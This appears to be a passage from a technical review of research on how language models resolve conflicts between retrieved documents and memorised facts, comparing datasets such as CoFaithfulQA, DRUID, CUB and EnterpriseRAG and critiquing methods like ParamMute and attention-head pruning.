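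Gema and colleagues tested the heads they had selected by ablating them while models answered questions about texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 highest-ranked heads reduced the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads chosen for literal copying reduced it to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference. Ablating heads chosen by a version of the method that used only attention reduced the score to 0.148, so including each head's output improved the selection. This advantage held in three of the six models, while two showed little difference. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version found the more important heads.

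The same ablations left recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic near their normal level, so reading from a document and recalling facts without one depend on partly separate heads. Literal copying also suffered in five of the six models, though less than interpretation did, so some of the selected heads serve both purposes. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. In the Gemma and OLMo models, ablating the literal-copying heads lowered MuSiQue accuracy more than ablating the selected heads did.

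These results allow another explanation for the 77.5% figure. Sun and colleagues took attention to the right span as evidence that the model had retrieved the information and then lost it. But the attention could come from heads like the first one in the Yuki example, which attend to the right words but add nothing useful. In that case, the information would never have reached the position where the model was generating text, so no later layer would have had to remove it.

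Measuring $\phi$ on contradicted spans could distinguish the two explanations. In the ultrasound example, where the correct number is 24, a researcher could check whether any head raised the score of 24 when the model was about to write 20. If heads raised that score and it then fell, the loss came later. Gema and colleagues scored heads only on questions that the model answered correctly, so their study doesn't show what these heads contribute when the model answers incorrectly.

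## Conflicts drawn from the model's own mistakes

Some researchers build conflicts from a model's own mistakes. They ask it questions without any context, select the ones it gets wrong, and ask those again with an unaltered passage that contains the right answer. A model that repeats its mistake has failed in the same way as one that names the former chief executive despite a correct announcement. This design supplies both the model's answer from memory and the document's answer, and the document is true. RAGTruth contains real errors but doesn't record what each model would have answered from memory. Constructed conflicts supply both answers, but the document is usually wrong.

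### How often models keep a wrong answer

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024). They used six public question sets that pair each question with a passage: Natural Questions, SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA and HotpotQA. In one example, the model answers from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the disease in the passage is cholera.

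A small model trained to recognise equivalent answers first removed every question the language model had answered correctly. A second classifier then removed wrong answers that the passage did not contradict, such as those that were too broad. For Llama2-7B, this left 6,916 of the 12,836 Natural Questions items.

With the passage in the prompt, models rarely repeated their mistakes. The table gives percentages of answers, averaged over the six sets.

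| Model | Kept its wrong answer | Gave the passage's answer | Gave another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.6 | 77.0 | 21.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.2 | 77.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5 | 80.6 | 15.9 |

Llama2-7B's memorisation ratio is therefore about 2%. The highest rates of kept answers were on TriviaQA, at 6.2% for Mixtral and 12.0% for GPT-3.5.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. They contrast their figures with those of Longpre and colleagues, who found that models kept up to 20% of their answers on altered Natural Questions passages and up to 75% on NewsQA. But the two studies also used different models and prompts. Kortukov and colleagues tried 30 instructions and kept the most accurate one for each dataset. For four of the six datasets, that instruction was to extract information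 directly from the context. Jeripity Venkata found that newer models follow even false documents almost every time under a similar instruction, so the low rates Kortukov and colleagues report may be due as much to the prompt as to the documents.

The scoring also makes kept answers look slightly rarer than they are. An answer counted as kept only if it matched the original word for word, so reworded mistakes appear in the last column of the table. Most answers in that column were not failures to read the passage. When Kortukov and colleagues labelled 100 of Mixtral's by hand, 42 had the wrong format and 23 were correct. The model picked the wrong part of the passage in 13 cases and misread a table in 12. Only four answers did not appear in the passage.

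The TriviaQA results suggest that some of the kept answers are also false alarms. GPT-3.5 kept 12.0% of its 766 wrong answers (about 92), and Llama2-7B kept 3.4% of its 2,555 (about 87). Across all five models, the count stays between roughly 54 and 92, although the number of conflicts varies more than threefold. A fixed set of faulty items would produce this pattern. If the reference answer is wrong and the models are right, the item enters every model's conflict set, and any model that keeps its correct answer is counted as ignoring the context. Better models would then appear to ignore the context more often, because they make fewer real mistakes and the faulty items are a larger share of their conflicts.

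### When the passage contains the wrong answer too

One question asks for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The model's wrong answer from memory was Beyoncé. The passage names Coldplay as the headliner but also mentions Beyoncé as a guest.

When Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage in 33% to 88% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% of all conflicts. Its failure rate was 4 to 11 percentage points higher when the passage contained the wrong answer. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias, meaning that what a model remembers interferes with how it reads.

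Part of the overlap would arise without any such interference. Suppose a model misreads the passage and picks a name from it at random. If the name matches the answer the model gave from memory, the researcher records a kept answer. Otherwise, the researcher records a new mistake. Such a misreading can therefore produce a kept answer only when the passage contains that answer.

Two interventions test the effect more directly. Kortukov and colleagues first disguised the wrong answer in the passage by replacing its first token with a space. On Natural Questions, this halved Llama2-7B's rate of kept answers, from 1.4% to 0.7%. But the share of correct answers barely changed (79.6% before and 79.3% after), so the model mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had trouble reading some of these passages anyway.

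They then did the reverse and inserted the wrong answer after the passage, with the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, Llama2-7B now kept its wrong answer 12.0% of the time instead of 0.4%, and its correct answers fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. A human reader would ignore the inserted name. The experiment lacks a comparison with another wrong name of the same type that the model had not already given as its answer. If inserting that name misled the model equally often, the cause would be a tendency to copy whatever stands just before the question, not memory.

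This matters for the two-part account because it assumes that a kept answer comes from the weights. When the passage contains "Beyoncé", a copying head can take the name from there instead. Suppressing late FFNs might then leave the answer unchanged, even though it matches the closed-book one.

Real documents often mention a model's memory answer, the one it gives without seeing the document. For example, an announcement of a new chief executive usually names the old one. Kortukov and colleagues estimated how often this happens by taking questions whose answers change over time and searching the source web pages for each model's memory answer. They found it on 23% to 34% of the pages, and between 44% and 62% of the answers they found were wrong. A test of FFNs on natural conflicts should therefore separate passages that mention the memory answer from passages that do not.

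Fine-tuning reduced the problem without targeting any particular component. After training on each question set, Llama2-7B kept 0.2% of its wrong answers on Natural Questions, down from 1.4%. Inserting the wrong answer raised the rate of kept answers by an average of 4.3 percentage points across the six sets, down from 7.9 before training.

### A stricter test of what the model believes

Kortukov and colleagues asked each question once, so a wrong answer could have been a guess the model would not repeat. Huang and colleagues built CoFaithfulQA from the same six question sets, but kept a question only if the model gave the same closed-book answer in at least half of its repeated attempts. They also required two language models to agree that this answer contradicted the passage.

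The second judge helps because false conflicts inflate the failure rate. If a judge treats "three" and "3" as different, a model that correctly repeats "three" seems to ignore its document. Kortukov and colleagues measured this effect by switching to exact matching and dropping their filters, which raised the share of answers that Llama2-7B kept on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 7.3%. Requiring two judges to agree removes false conflicts that only one judge flags, although language models probably make some of the same mistakes.

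A majority answer can still be a weak belief. If a model alternates between two names and gives one of them 60% of the time, that name passes the filter. So does an uninformed guess that the model makes every time.

On CoFaithfulQA, Llama-3-8B gave the context answer 63.4% of the time and the memory answer 10.9% of the time, averaged over the six sets. The memory-answer rate is several times the rates Kortukov and colleagues found on the same sources. The majority filter may have contributed to this gap by selecting firmer beliefs, but the models, prompts and scoring also differed.

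### Choosing layers to switch off

Huang and colleagues developed ParamMute to make models follow such passages. For each layer, they measured the activation ratio, the share of key-value pairs that are active while the model processes a text, and compared it between faithful and unfaithful responses. Unfaithful responses had higher ratios in the middle-to-late FFNs, and ParamMute selects the eight layers with the largest difference.

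Like ReDeEP's Parametric Knowledge Score, the activation ratio does not show which answer a layer promotes. A layer with many active pairs could be promoting the memory answer, the context answer or neither. The ratio also does not measure how strongly each pair responds.

Another difficulty is that Huang and colleagues define an unfaithful response as one that contradicts the retrieved passage or is irrelevant to it, but apply the label to the model's closed-book answer. The model gave that answer without seeing the passage, so it could not have ignored the passage. This weakens the evidence whichever response the activations come from. Ratios from closed-book answers would show how FFNs behave when a model recalls something false rather than something true, with no document to override. Ratios from answers written with the passage would be mislabeled, because the model usually follows the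 passage on these questions.

A cleaner comparison would use only conflict questions, include the passage in every prompt, and group the questions by whether the model's final answer came from the passage or from memory. At a memory-answer rate of 10.9%, a thousand questions would yield about 109 failures.

ParamMute then multiplies the activations in the chosen layers by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\text{FF}_\ell(x) = \lambda \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

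Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, so eight of the model's 32 FFNs add nothing to the residual stream. In *PIP-KAG*, an earlier version of the work, Huang and Liu (2025) pruned the layers instead, which made the model 13% smaller.

Finally, ParamMute retrains the model through an added module. For a question $q$ with passage $c$ and correct answer $y^*$, the training rewards the model for giving the right answer with the passage, by raising $\log P(y^* \mid q, c)$, and penalises it for giving that answer without the passage, by lowering $\log P(y^* \mid q)$. The retraining alone therefore discourages recall, wherever in the network the recall takes place.

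### How much the suppression contributes

The ablations separate the effect of the suppression from that of the retraining. The table shows average results on CoFaithfulQA, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Context recall (%) | Memory recall (%) | Memorisation ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Retrained, nothing suppressed | 69.47 | 7.01 | 9.2 |
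| Retrained, attention suppressed | 68.35 | 6.81 | 9.1 |
| Retrained, FFNs suppressed (ParamMute) | 69.54 | 6.18 | 8.2 |

Retraining alone accounts for almost the entire gain in context recall. Suppressing the FFNs as well adds only 0.07 percentage points. Suppression has a larger effect on memory recall, lowering it by a further 0.83 points, about 18% of the combined reduction of 4.7 points.

The evidence for FFNs over attention is even weaker. Suppressing attention instead of FFNs left memory recall only 0.63 points higher and context recall more than a point lower. Both differences are in the direction expected if FFNs mainly supply memory and attention mainly carries information from the document. But both models were retrained after the suppression, so each could have adapted to what it had lost.

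Other trained systems gave similar results. On ConFiQA, Huang and colleagues compared ParamMute with four training methods that do not suppress any layers, and all five reached an average context recall between 66% and 71%.

Suppression without retraining is the most informative condition for studying the mechanism, because nothing else in the model has changed. Huang and colleagues scored how similar the replies in each condition were to the two answers, where 1 means the texts are the same.

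| Condition | Similarity to context answer | Similarity to memory answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Passage, unmodified model | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Passage, FFNs suppressed only | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Passage, full ParamMute | 0.91 | 0.59 |

Suppression alone made the replies less like the memory answer, but also much less like the context answer. At 0.63, they were barely closer to the context answer than replies written with no passage. If late FFNs had only been overriding the document, suppressing them should have brought the replies closer to it. The result looks more like general damage, which the retraining then repaired.

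The ablation results suggest the opposite, since a version without the retraining step has a context recall of 68.57%, about five points better than the unmodified model. Both measures could be right if the suppressed model usually included the correct name in a reply that was otherwise long or garbled, because recall depends on whether the answer appears, while similarity depends on the whole text. Reading a sample of the replies would settle this. If the 68.57% is accurate, suppression and retraining each achieve most of the improvement alone, and combining them adds little. FFN suppression would then be a workable substitute for training, and the 0.07 points would understate its effect.

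Huang and colleagues also tried suppressing early, middle and randomly chosen layers, but suppressing the layers selected by activation ratio worked best. This is some evidence that the ratio identifies useful layers to suppress, although the layers a model can most easily do without would also do well in such a test. Suppressing more layers steadily reduced memory recall, but beyond ten layers context recall dropped sharply. A model evidently needs its late FFNs to read context as well as to recall facts from memory.

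### Two very different ratios for one model

The unmodified Llama-3-8B has a memorisation ratio of 8% to 21% on the six sets of CoFaithfulQA. On ConFiQA, where the passages state altered Wikidata facts, it averages 15.2% context recall and 21% memory recall, which gives a memorisation ratio of about 58%. The model therefore appears to ignore documents either most of the time or seldom, depending on which dataset is used.

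Much of this difference could come from how strongly the model holds the beliefs in each dataset. Models tend to get a fact right when it appeared often in their training data, and wrong when it appeared rarely or in conflicting versions. A dataset built from a model's mistakes therefore contains more weakly held beliefs than one built from its correct answers.

The logit difference shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose that memory and document contribute separately, and that the document adds a fixed amount $d$ in favour of its own answer:

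$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P_{\text{memory}}(\text{context answer})}{P_{\text{memory}}(\text{memory answer})} + d.$$

If $d = 5$, then in a typical mistake the model might give the wrong name a probability of 0.45 from memory and the right name 0.30. The first term is then −0.4, $\Delta$ is 4.6, and the memory answer gets 1% of the two answers' combined probability. For the capital of Poland, the model might give Warsaw 0.95 from memory and London 0.0001. The first term is then −9.2, $\Delta$ is −4.2, and the memory answer gets 98%. The document has the same influence in both cases, and no component has malfunctioned.

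The example also shows why the truth of a belief is hard to separate from its strength. A model has no access to the truth except through what it has learned, but when its answer is wrong, it has often learned something about the right one too. A true passage then supports a name to which the model already gave some probability, which a false passage usually does not. True passages also fit what else the model has learned about the subject.

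In four of the five newer models that Jeripity Venkata tested, whether a belief was correct did not predict how easily one sentence could displace it. A belief's strength and truth may therefore explain less in current models than in Llama-3-8B.

Neither dataset focuses on outdated facts. A model that names last year's chief executive gives an answer that used to be true and may have appeared thousands of times in its training data. That answer is as strongly memorized as those in ConFiQA, but it is now false, like those in CoFaithfulQA. Most wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions were never true, so a low ratio on them gives limited reassurance about outdated facts, the case for which developers most want retrieval.

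CoFaithfulQA also uses passages that people wrote, whereas ConFiQA replaces names in generated descriptions and can leave in other details that still match the original fact. Xie and colleagues found that models accept a false answer more readily from a fluent passage than from an edited one, so style probably accounts for some of the gap.

Prompting more than doubled Llama-3-8B's context recall on ConFiQA's single-fact set, but changed the average on CoFaithfulQA by only about one point. Many of the ConFiQA failures therefore seem to happen because the question doesn't make clear that the answer should come from the false passage, rather than because the model can't read the passage. CoFaithfulQA's passages are true, so a prompt has much less of this ambiguity to remove.

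Answers that match neither source distort the comparison further. On the ConFiQA set where every fact is false, the memorisation ratio of 75% is calculated from only 18% of the answers. The model's memory recall there is not far above its CoFaithfulQA average, so the ratio is high mainly because few answers match the context.

Editing the CoFaithfulQA passages would help to separate these explanations. For a question the model gets wrong, a researcher could replace the true answer in the passage with a false answer different from the model's own. This would change whether the document is true but leave the model's belief and most of the text the same. If the memorisation ratio stayed near 15%, the document's truth would matter little. Comparing these questions with ones the model answers correctly and with equal confidence, also using edited passages, would then test whether the model keeps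 correct beliefs more often than mistaken ones when a document contradicts them.

### Mistakes that a model stands by

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can search the web or run code. To identify firm beliefs, they had the underlying model answer each question without tools before the task, then asked whether it stood by its answer. A question counted as a natural conflict if the model stood by a wrong answer.

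By this check, few of a model's mistakes may be real beliefs. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, GPT-5 gave 1,179 wrong answers from memory but stood by only 51 (4%). On MoNaCo, whose questions require combining facts from many documents, it stood by 261 of 358 (73%). A dataset built from a model's mistakes can therefore consist mostly of guesses or mostly of real beliefs, depending on the questions.

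Holding a wrong belief did not consistently make the agents less accurate. GPT-5 answered 30.1% of the MoNaCo conflict questions correctly and 50.2% of the control questions, but the controls were different questions, and the model already knew the answer to 308 of the 433. BrowseComp gives a better comparison because GPT-5 had firm beliefs about very few of the controls. There it answered 29.4% of the conflict questions and 28.3% of the controls correctly. This shows no loss of accuracy, though with 51 conflict questions a moderate loss could go unnoticed. Some other groups were even smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.8% on conflict questions and 56.0% on controls in GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, but there were only 11 conflict questions.

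Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues report accuracy on these tasks but not how often an agent's final answer repeated its original belief, so their results do not give a memorisation ratio. An agent can also fail without ignoring its context, if it never finds the right document.

Some agents found the relevant evidence and still answered incorrectly. In runs that ended with an incorrect answer, mentions of the correct one were concentrated in the first tenth of the run. The agents rarely told the user about conflicts they had not resolved. Only 1.6% of GPT-5's wrong answers to MoNaCo conflict questions mentioned a specific disagreement or alternative. Instructing the model to acknowledge conflicts raised this share to 60.7%, but accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

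A failure over many steps is harder to trace to a component of the model than a wrong one-word answer. Once an agent writes its initial belief into its notes, the belief is part of the context, and copying heads can retrieve it at every later step. Masking the belief in the notes, as Kortukov and colleagues did in their passages, and then rerunning the final step would show whether the agent was still recalling the wrong answer from its weights or only copying it from the notes.

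## Constructed conflicts compared with real retrieved evidence

CoFaithfulQA and the test by Kortukov and colleagues use unaltered passages, but only ones that contain the right answer. A search system can't select passages that way because it has no answer to check them against, so some of the passages it returns will be unrelated to the question, incomplete or wrong.

### Five kinds of retrieval error

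An edited-fact dataset such as CounterFact or NQ-Swap gives the model a text that clearly states a wrong answer to the question. Of the five kinds of error below, only false text closely resembles this.

Real retrieved evidence can include irrelevant text. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from the operational logs of Chinese enterprises. One of its legal questions comes with 20 documents, many of them about a neighbouring field, such as litigation law instead of reconsideration law. An edited-fact dataset contains no irrelevant text unless the researcher adds it, because the altered text always answers the question.

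**Insufficient text.** DRUID, a dataset of fact-checked claims introduced in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024), includes the claim that Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala. The retrieved text reports that Guatemala wants to intervene in a court case between Belize and Honduras over the islands, which is relevant but doesn't settle who owns them. When the text doesn't contain the answer, a model that answers from memory doesn't contradict the text, but its answer is still unsupported. Edited-fact datasets leave out this error too, though it is common. On 227 EnterpriseRAG questions whose documents lacked the answer, the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer 42.7% of the time, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct only 6.6%.

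**Outdated text.** EnterpriseRAG's energy questions include maintenance procedures that changed when a company replaced its business software. An outdated fact resembles an edited one only superficially, because researchers choose edited facts to differ from what the model remembers, while an outdated document matches the model's memory if the model has memorised the same outdated answer.

Retrieved documents can contradict each other, as when a company's audit report and management report give different revenue figures. Most edited-fact prompts contain only one document, although Xie and colleagues also tested pairs of opposing passages.

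Edited-fact datasets do represent cases where the retrieved text is false. For example, one ConflictQA passage names Michael Figgis, rather than Dmitri Shostakovich, as the composer of *The Nose* and quotes an invented interview to support the claim.

How common each error is depends on the source of the questions. Of the 486 naturally occurring cases in EnterpriseRAG, 447 involved irrelevant documents, 27 contradictions and 12 missing information. Miao and colleagues had to create the rest of the contradictions and gaps. In DRUID, by contrast, 451 of the 1,329 claims (34%) have at least one supporting text and one refuting text. Fact-checkers choose claims that people dispute, so this rate is probably higher than for ordinary questions.

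### How DRUID was built

Hagström and colleagues took most of their claims from fact-checking organisations in several countries and the rest from a dataset on territorial disputes. They searched for each claim on Google and Bing, took the top 20 results from each, and split the pages into chunks of up to 200 words. A ranking model scored how well each chunk matched the claim. They removed sentences that nearly repeated the claim because the ranking model favoured them.

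For each claim, they kept text from up to four pages, joining the best chunks from each page into a single piece of at most 300 words. Where possible, they included at least two pieces that predated the claim and so could not contain the fact-checkers' verdict. They also added the summary from the original fact-checking article. This gave 5,490 claim-evidence pairs.

Two crowd workers labelled each claim-evidence pair. They first judged whether the evidence was relevant, then whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Insufficient evidence could still lean one way, contradict itself or be neutral. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71 overall (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 depending on the source of the claims.

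The evidence was insufficient in 2,730 pairs (about half), refuted the claim in 1,760, supported it in 909 and was irrelevant in only 91. About 17% of the evidence consists of the fact-checkers' own summaries, which presumably tend to support or refute the claim, so the share of insufficient evidence is probably higher among the texts found by the search.

Hagström and colleagues rewrote the items in CounterFact and ConflictQA as claims with evidence to compare them with DRUID. In CounterFact, a false statement such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC" is both the claim and its supporting evidence. The true sentence, which names Google as the employer, is the refuting evidence.

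| Property of the evidence | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Repeats the claim word for word | 50% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Contains hedging words | 0.1% | 15.3% | 36.5% |
| Insufficient to judge the claim | 0% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Average perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B | 173 | 7.6 | 16.1 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. CounterFact's perplexity is high partly because its statements are false and partly because short texts give a model little to predict from. By these measures, ConflictQA's passages are much closer to DRUID's evidence than CounterFact's sentences are.

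The zeros for insufficient evidence arise because the researchers assigned the labels without checking each text. One ConflictQA claim places the village of Domašov in the Czech Republic, but its "supporting" evidence is about the houses of a religious community and mentions the Czech Republic only in a list of countries. Another passage, labelled as refuting the claim that Canada's women's field hockey team plays field hockey, says only that the team also plays football. A model that doesn't follow either text has interpreted it correctly. Hagström and colleagues picked both items to illustrate poor context use, so these examples don't show how common such labels are.

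### How often evidence and memory disagree

Hagström and colleagues first asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B whether each claim was true, without showing them any evidence. They counted a memory conflict when the model's answer opposed the evidence. For Llama, supporting evidence conflicted with memory in 97.41% of CounterFact items and 58.09% of DRUID items. In ConflictQA, refuting evidence conflicted with memory in 71.16% of items.

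These figures use the type of evidence that conflicts more often in each dataset. The other type conflicted in 2.59% of CounterFact items, 28.83% of ConflictQA items and 7.10% of DRUID items. Both constructed datasets pair every claim with one text on each side, so one of the two always opposes the model's answer, and the overall conflict rate is about 50% by design. In DRUID, Llama's answer conflicted with the evidence in 653 of the 5,490 pairs, or 12%, so the difference between constructed and real evidence is larger overall than in the headline figures.

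Some of the DRUID conflicts may not involve a remembered fact. Without evidence, Llama answered "False" for 92% of the pairs with refuting evidence, but also for 58% of those with supporting evidence. Hagström and colleagues deliberately included many claims from after 2023, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. The model may tend to call unfamiliar claims false. Suppressing a feed-forward layer that stores facts would probably not correct such an answer.

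The next table shows Llama's answers before and after it was given the evidence, as percentages calculated from the published counts. Llama answered "None" when it was undecided.

| Evidence | Opposed it beforehand | Opposed it afterwards | Undecided afterwards | Agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, supporting | 97.4 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 74.4 |
| ConflictQA, refuting | 71.2 | 35.2 | 51.7 | 13.1 |
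| DRUID, supporting | 58.1 | 13.6 | 31.4 | 55.0 |

After reading the evidence, Llama was more often undecided than opposed to it in all three datasets. In CounterFact, it never kept its original "False". The two-part account explains why a model might state a remembered answer despite a document, but not why it would read the document and decline to judge. In DRUID, this second failure was more than twice as common as the first.

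### Measuring movement towards the evidence

A model can move towards the evidence without changing its answer. Hagström and colleagues therefore defined a score called accumulated context usage (ACU). For a claim $C$, evidence $E$ and each possible answer $t$ (True, False or None), they divide the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

$$\Delta P(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{1 - P(t \mid C)} & \text{if the probability rises or stays the same,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{P(t \mid C)} & \text{if it falls.} \end{cases}$$

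They then add the three values, counting a rise as positive for the answer the evidence supports and negative for the other two:

$$\text{ACU} = \sum_t D(t)\, \Delta P(t), \qquad D(t) = \pm 1.$$

The published formula also divides by three, but the reported scores were not divided, so they range from −3 to 3. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence, which Hagström and colleagues call context repulsion.

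One DRUID claim is that coloured blocks on toothpaste tubes show whether the ingredients are safe. The evidence refutes it by explaining that the blocks help machines find where to cut and seal the tube. After reading this, Llama raised the probability of "False" from 0.64 to 0.76 and lowered that of "True" from 0.14 to 0.02. "None" stayed at 0.21. The three terms are

$$\Delta P(\text{False}) = \frac{0.12}{0.36} \approx 0.33, \qquad \Delta P(\text{True}) = \frac{-0.12}{0.14} \approx -0.86, \qquad \Delta P(\text{None}) = 0,$$

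so the ACU is 0.33 + 0.86 = 1.19 (1.16 with unrounded probabilities). "False" gained as much probability as "True" lost, but the loss contributes more than twice as much to the score, because "True" had little to lose. A high ACU can therefore come mainly from ruling out an answer that the model already thought unlikely.

The average scores were as follows.

| Dataset | Llama, supporting | Llama, refuting | Pythia, supporting | Pythia, refuting |
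|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
| ConflictQA | 1.65 | −0.22 | 1.75 | −0.66 |
| DRUID | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

On the constructed sets, three of the four ACU averages for refuting evidence are negative, whereas on DRUID no average for clearly supporting or refuting evidence is negative. Individual DRUID items can still have a negative ACU. For example, one text confirms that carbon dioxide is rising faster than at any time in the past 50,000 years, yet adding it to the prompt lowered Llama's probability for "True" from 0.67 to 0.26, an ACU of about −1.1.

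In CounterFact, repulsion often can't be memory overriding the document, because the refuting evidence is the true sentence, which agrees with Llama's memory. When the claim that Airbus produces the Honda SFX was paired with the evidence that Honda produces it, Llama's probability for "False" fell from 0.64 to 0.37, while "None" rose from 0.16 to 0.42. The prompt asked whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim, and a sentence naming another producer doesn't explicitly deny the claim. The negative score probably reflects this odd wording more than any competition between memory and context.

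The prompts also weaken the comparison between datasets. Hagström and colleagues tuned them on 390 DRUID samples to make the models use context as much as possible, which favours DRUID. With the tuned prompt, Llama's average ACU was 0.84 on DRUID, 0.74 on CounterFact and 0.71 on ConflictQA. With a plain prompt without examples, DRUID had the lowest score, at 0.34, compared with 0.57 and 0.56 for the other two. Pythia also received a different question from Llama, which was whether the claim was true or false based on the evidence, so the wording may explain part of the gap between the two models.

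Hagström and colleagues then looked for features of the text that predict the ACU. No single feature predicted it well in DRUID. Overlap between claim and evidence had the strongest correlation with the ACU for supporting texts in ConflictQA, but correlated only weakly with it in DRUID. References to outside sources correlated only weakly with it in both datasets. Llama was less likely to follow long refuting texts, and both models were more likely to follow refuting evidence from fact-checking sites. Fact-checking articles tend to address the claim directly and give several arguments, so several features may work together. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a dataset built to vary one feature at a time may overstate how much that feature matters in retrieved text.

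### Which improvements survive on realistic data

If constructed conflicts were a good stand-in for retrieval, a method that makes models follow edited facts should also help with retrieved documents. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods, including Jin and colleagues' head-pruning method PH3, on up to nine models. It used CounterFact, Natural Questions (NQ) and DRUID.

Each dataset has three types of context. Gold contexts contain the right answer, conflicting contexts support a different one, and irrelevant contexts should have no effect. The score is the percentage of answers that match the context or, for irrelevant contexts, the percentage that match the model's answers without context.

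Of the datasets, only DRUID uses unaltered contexts. The conflicting NQ contexts are real Wikipedia passages in which the researchers replaced the answer, so they are still substitution conflicts. Many DRUID contexts provide insufficient evidence, and the correct response to these is "None", so the DRUID score largely measures whether a model abstains when it should.

The table shows average scores, calculated from the published results, on conflicting contexts for the six models the researchers tested PH3 on. COIECD is a variant of context-aware decoding designed to detect conflicts before adjusting the predictions.

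| Method | CounterFact | NQ | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| PH3, pruned for context | 85.2 | 51.9 | 38.4 |
| Better prompt | 97.3 | 55.2 | 26.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 75.2 | 53.5 | 10.3 |
| COIECD | 41.0 | 51.7 | 29.8 |

Pruning heads raised the score by 35 points on CounterFact but lowered it slightly on NQ. The nine-point gain on DRUID comes almost entirely from two base models. On conflicting DRUID contexts, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 11.6% to 40.4% and Qwen2.5-7B from 23.6% to 50.1%, while the other four models changed by between −5.6 and +4.3 points. On gold contexts, the scores of the two Qwen models dropped by 21 and 8 points, respectively. Pruning would cause both the gains and the drops if it made these two models answer "None" more often.

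PH3 had an advantage on CounterFact because Hagström, Kim and colleagues used that type of data to find the heads. For NQ and DRUID, they adjusted only how many heads to prune. The poor transfer therefore shows that heads chosen on one-sentence conflicts are not reliably useful on other data, but not whether heads chosen on retrieved evidence would work better. In Jin and colleagues' retrieval test, pruning had helped GPT-2 XL answer NQ questions from five passages. In CUB, where the model sees one passage, its score on gold NQ contexts fell from 43.0% to 42.3% with pruning.

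Improving the prompt helped more than pruning heads on CounterFact but, like pruning, did little on NQ and DRUID. This may be because the default CounterFact prompt contained only the context and a sentence to complete, or a very brief instruction for tuned models, whereas the NQ and DRUID prompts already had task instructions and examples. Hagström, Kim and colleagues suggest that some methods may help only when the original prompt is poor. If so, pruning heads on CounterFact mostly compensates for an unclear prompt.

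Pruning for context also made Qwen2.5-7B worse at ignoring irrelevant context. When CounterFact's context was irrelevant, the model matched its own earlier answer 79.0% of the time before pruning and 16.7% afterwards. None of the seven methods did well on all three types of context. CUB includes no method that suppresses feed-forward layers, so it tests only the attention half of the two-part account.

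CounterFact ranks models in the opposite order from NQ and DRUID. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL, from 2019, followed 96.4% of the conflicting contexts, while the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B followed 4.9%. The larger model led by 59.9% to 37.6% on NQ and by 43.2% to 7.3% on DRUID. A researcher who used only CounterFact might conclude that the newer model had largely lost the ability to use its context.

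One of the other methods prompts the model to judge whether the context is relevant before answering. The tuned Qwen2.5-32B labelled 92.5% of the conflicting NQ passages relevant, but only 19.6% of the conflicting CounterFact sentences. A typical justification stated the true fact and concluded that the context was irrelevant, even though the prompt instructed models to ignore their own knowledge. In these cases, the model had processed the false sentence and rejected it, so a search for a component that failed to carry the sentence forward would target the wrong kind of failure. This behaviour is not universal, since Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model, labelled 99.9% of the same sentences relevant.

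### Evidence that constructed conflicts can stand in for natural ones

However, when Hagström and colleagues rewrote CounterFact as true-or-false claims and repeated the attention-head interventions on Pythia, the effects hardly changed. The heads therefore do more than complete one sentence pattern. But the test kept the same facts and one-sentence evidence, so it doesn't address the reversals that Li and colleagues saw between sentences and passages. It also covers only one model.

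EnterpriseRAG allows a more direct comparison. Of its 309 contradictions, 27 occurred naturally, and a language model created the other 282 by altering a fact in a retrieved text. Miao and colleagues checked whether 13 models pointed out the contradiction in their answers. On average, the models did so in 36.0% of the natural cases and 32.2% of the synthetic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). They followed every instruction in the prompt in 16.0% of the natural cases and 15.6% of the synthetic ones.

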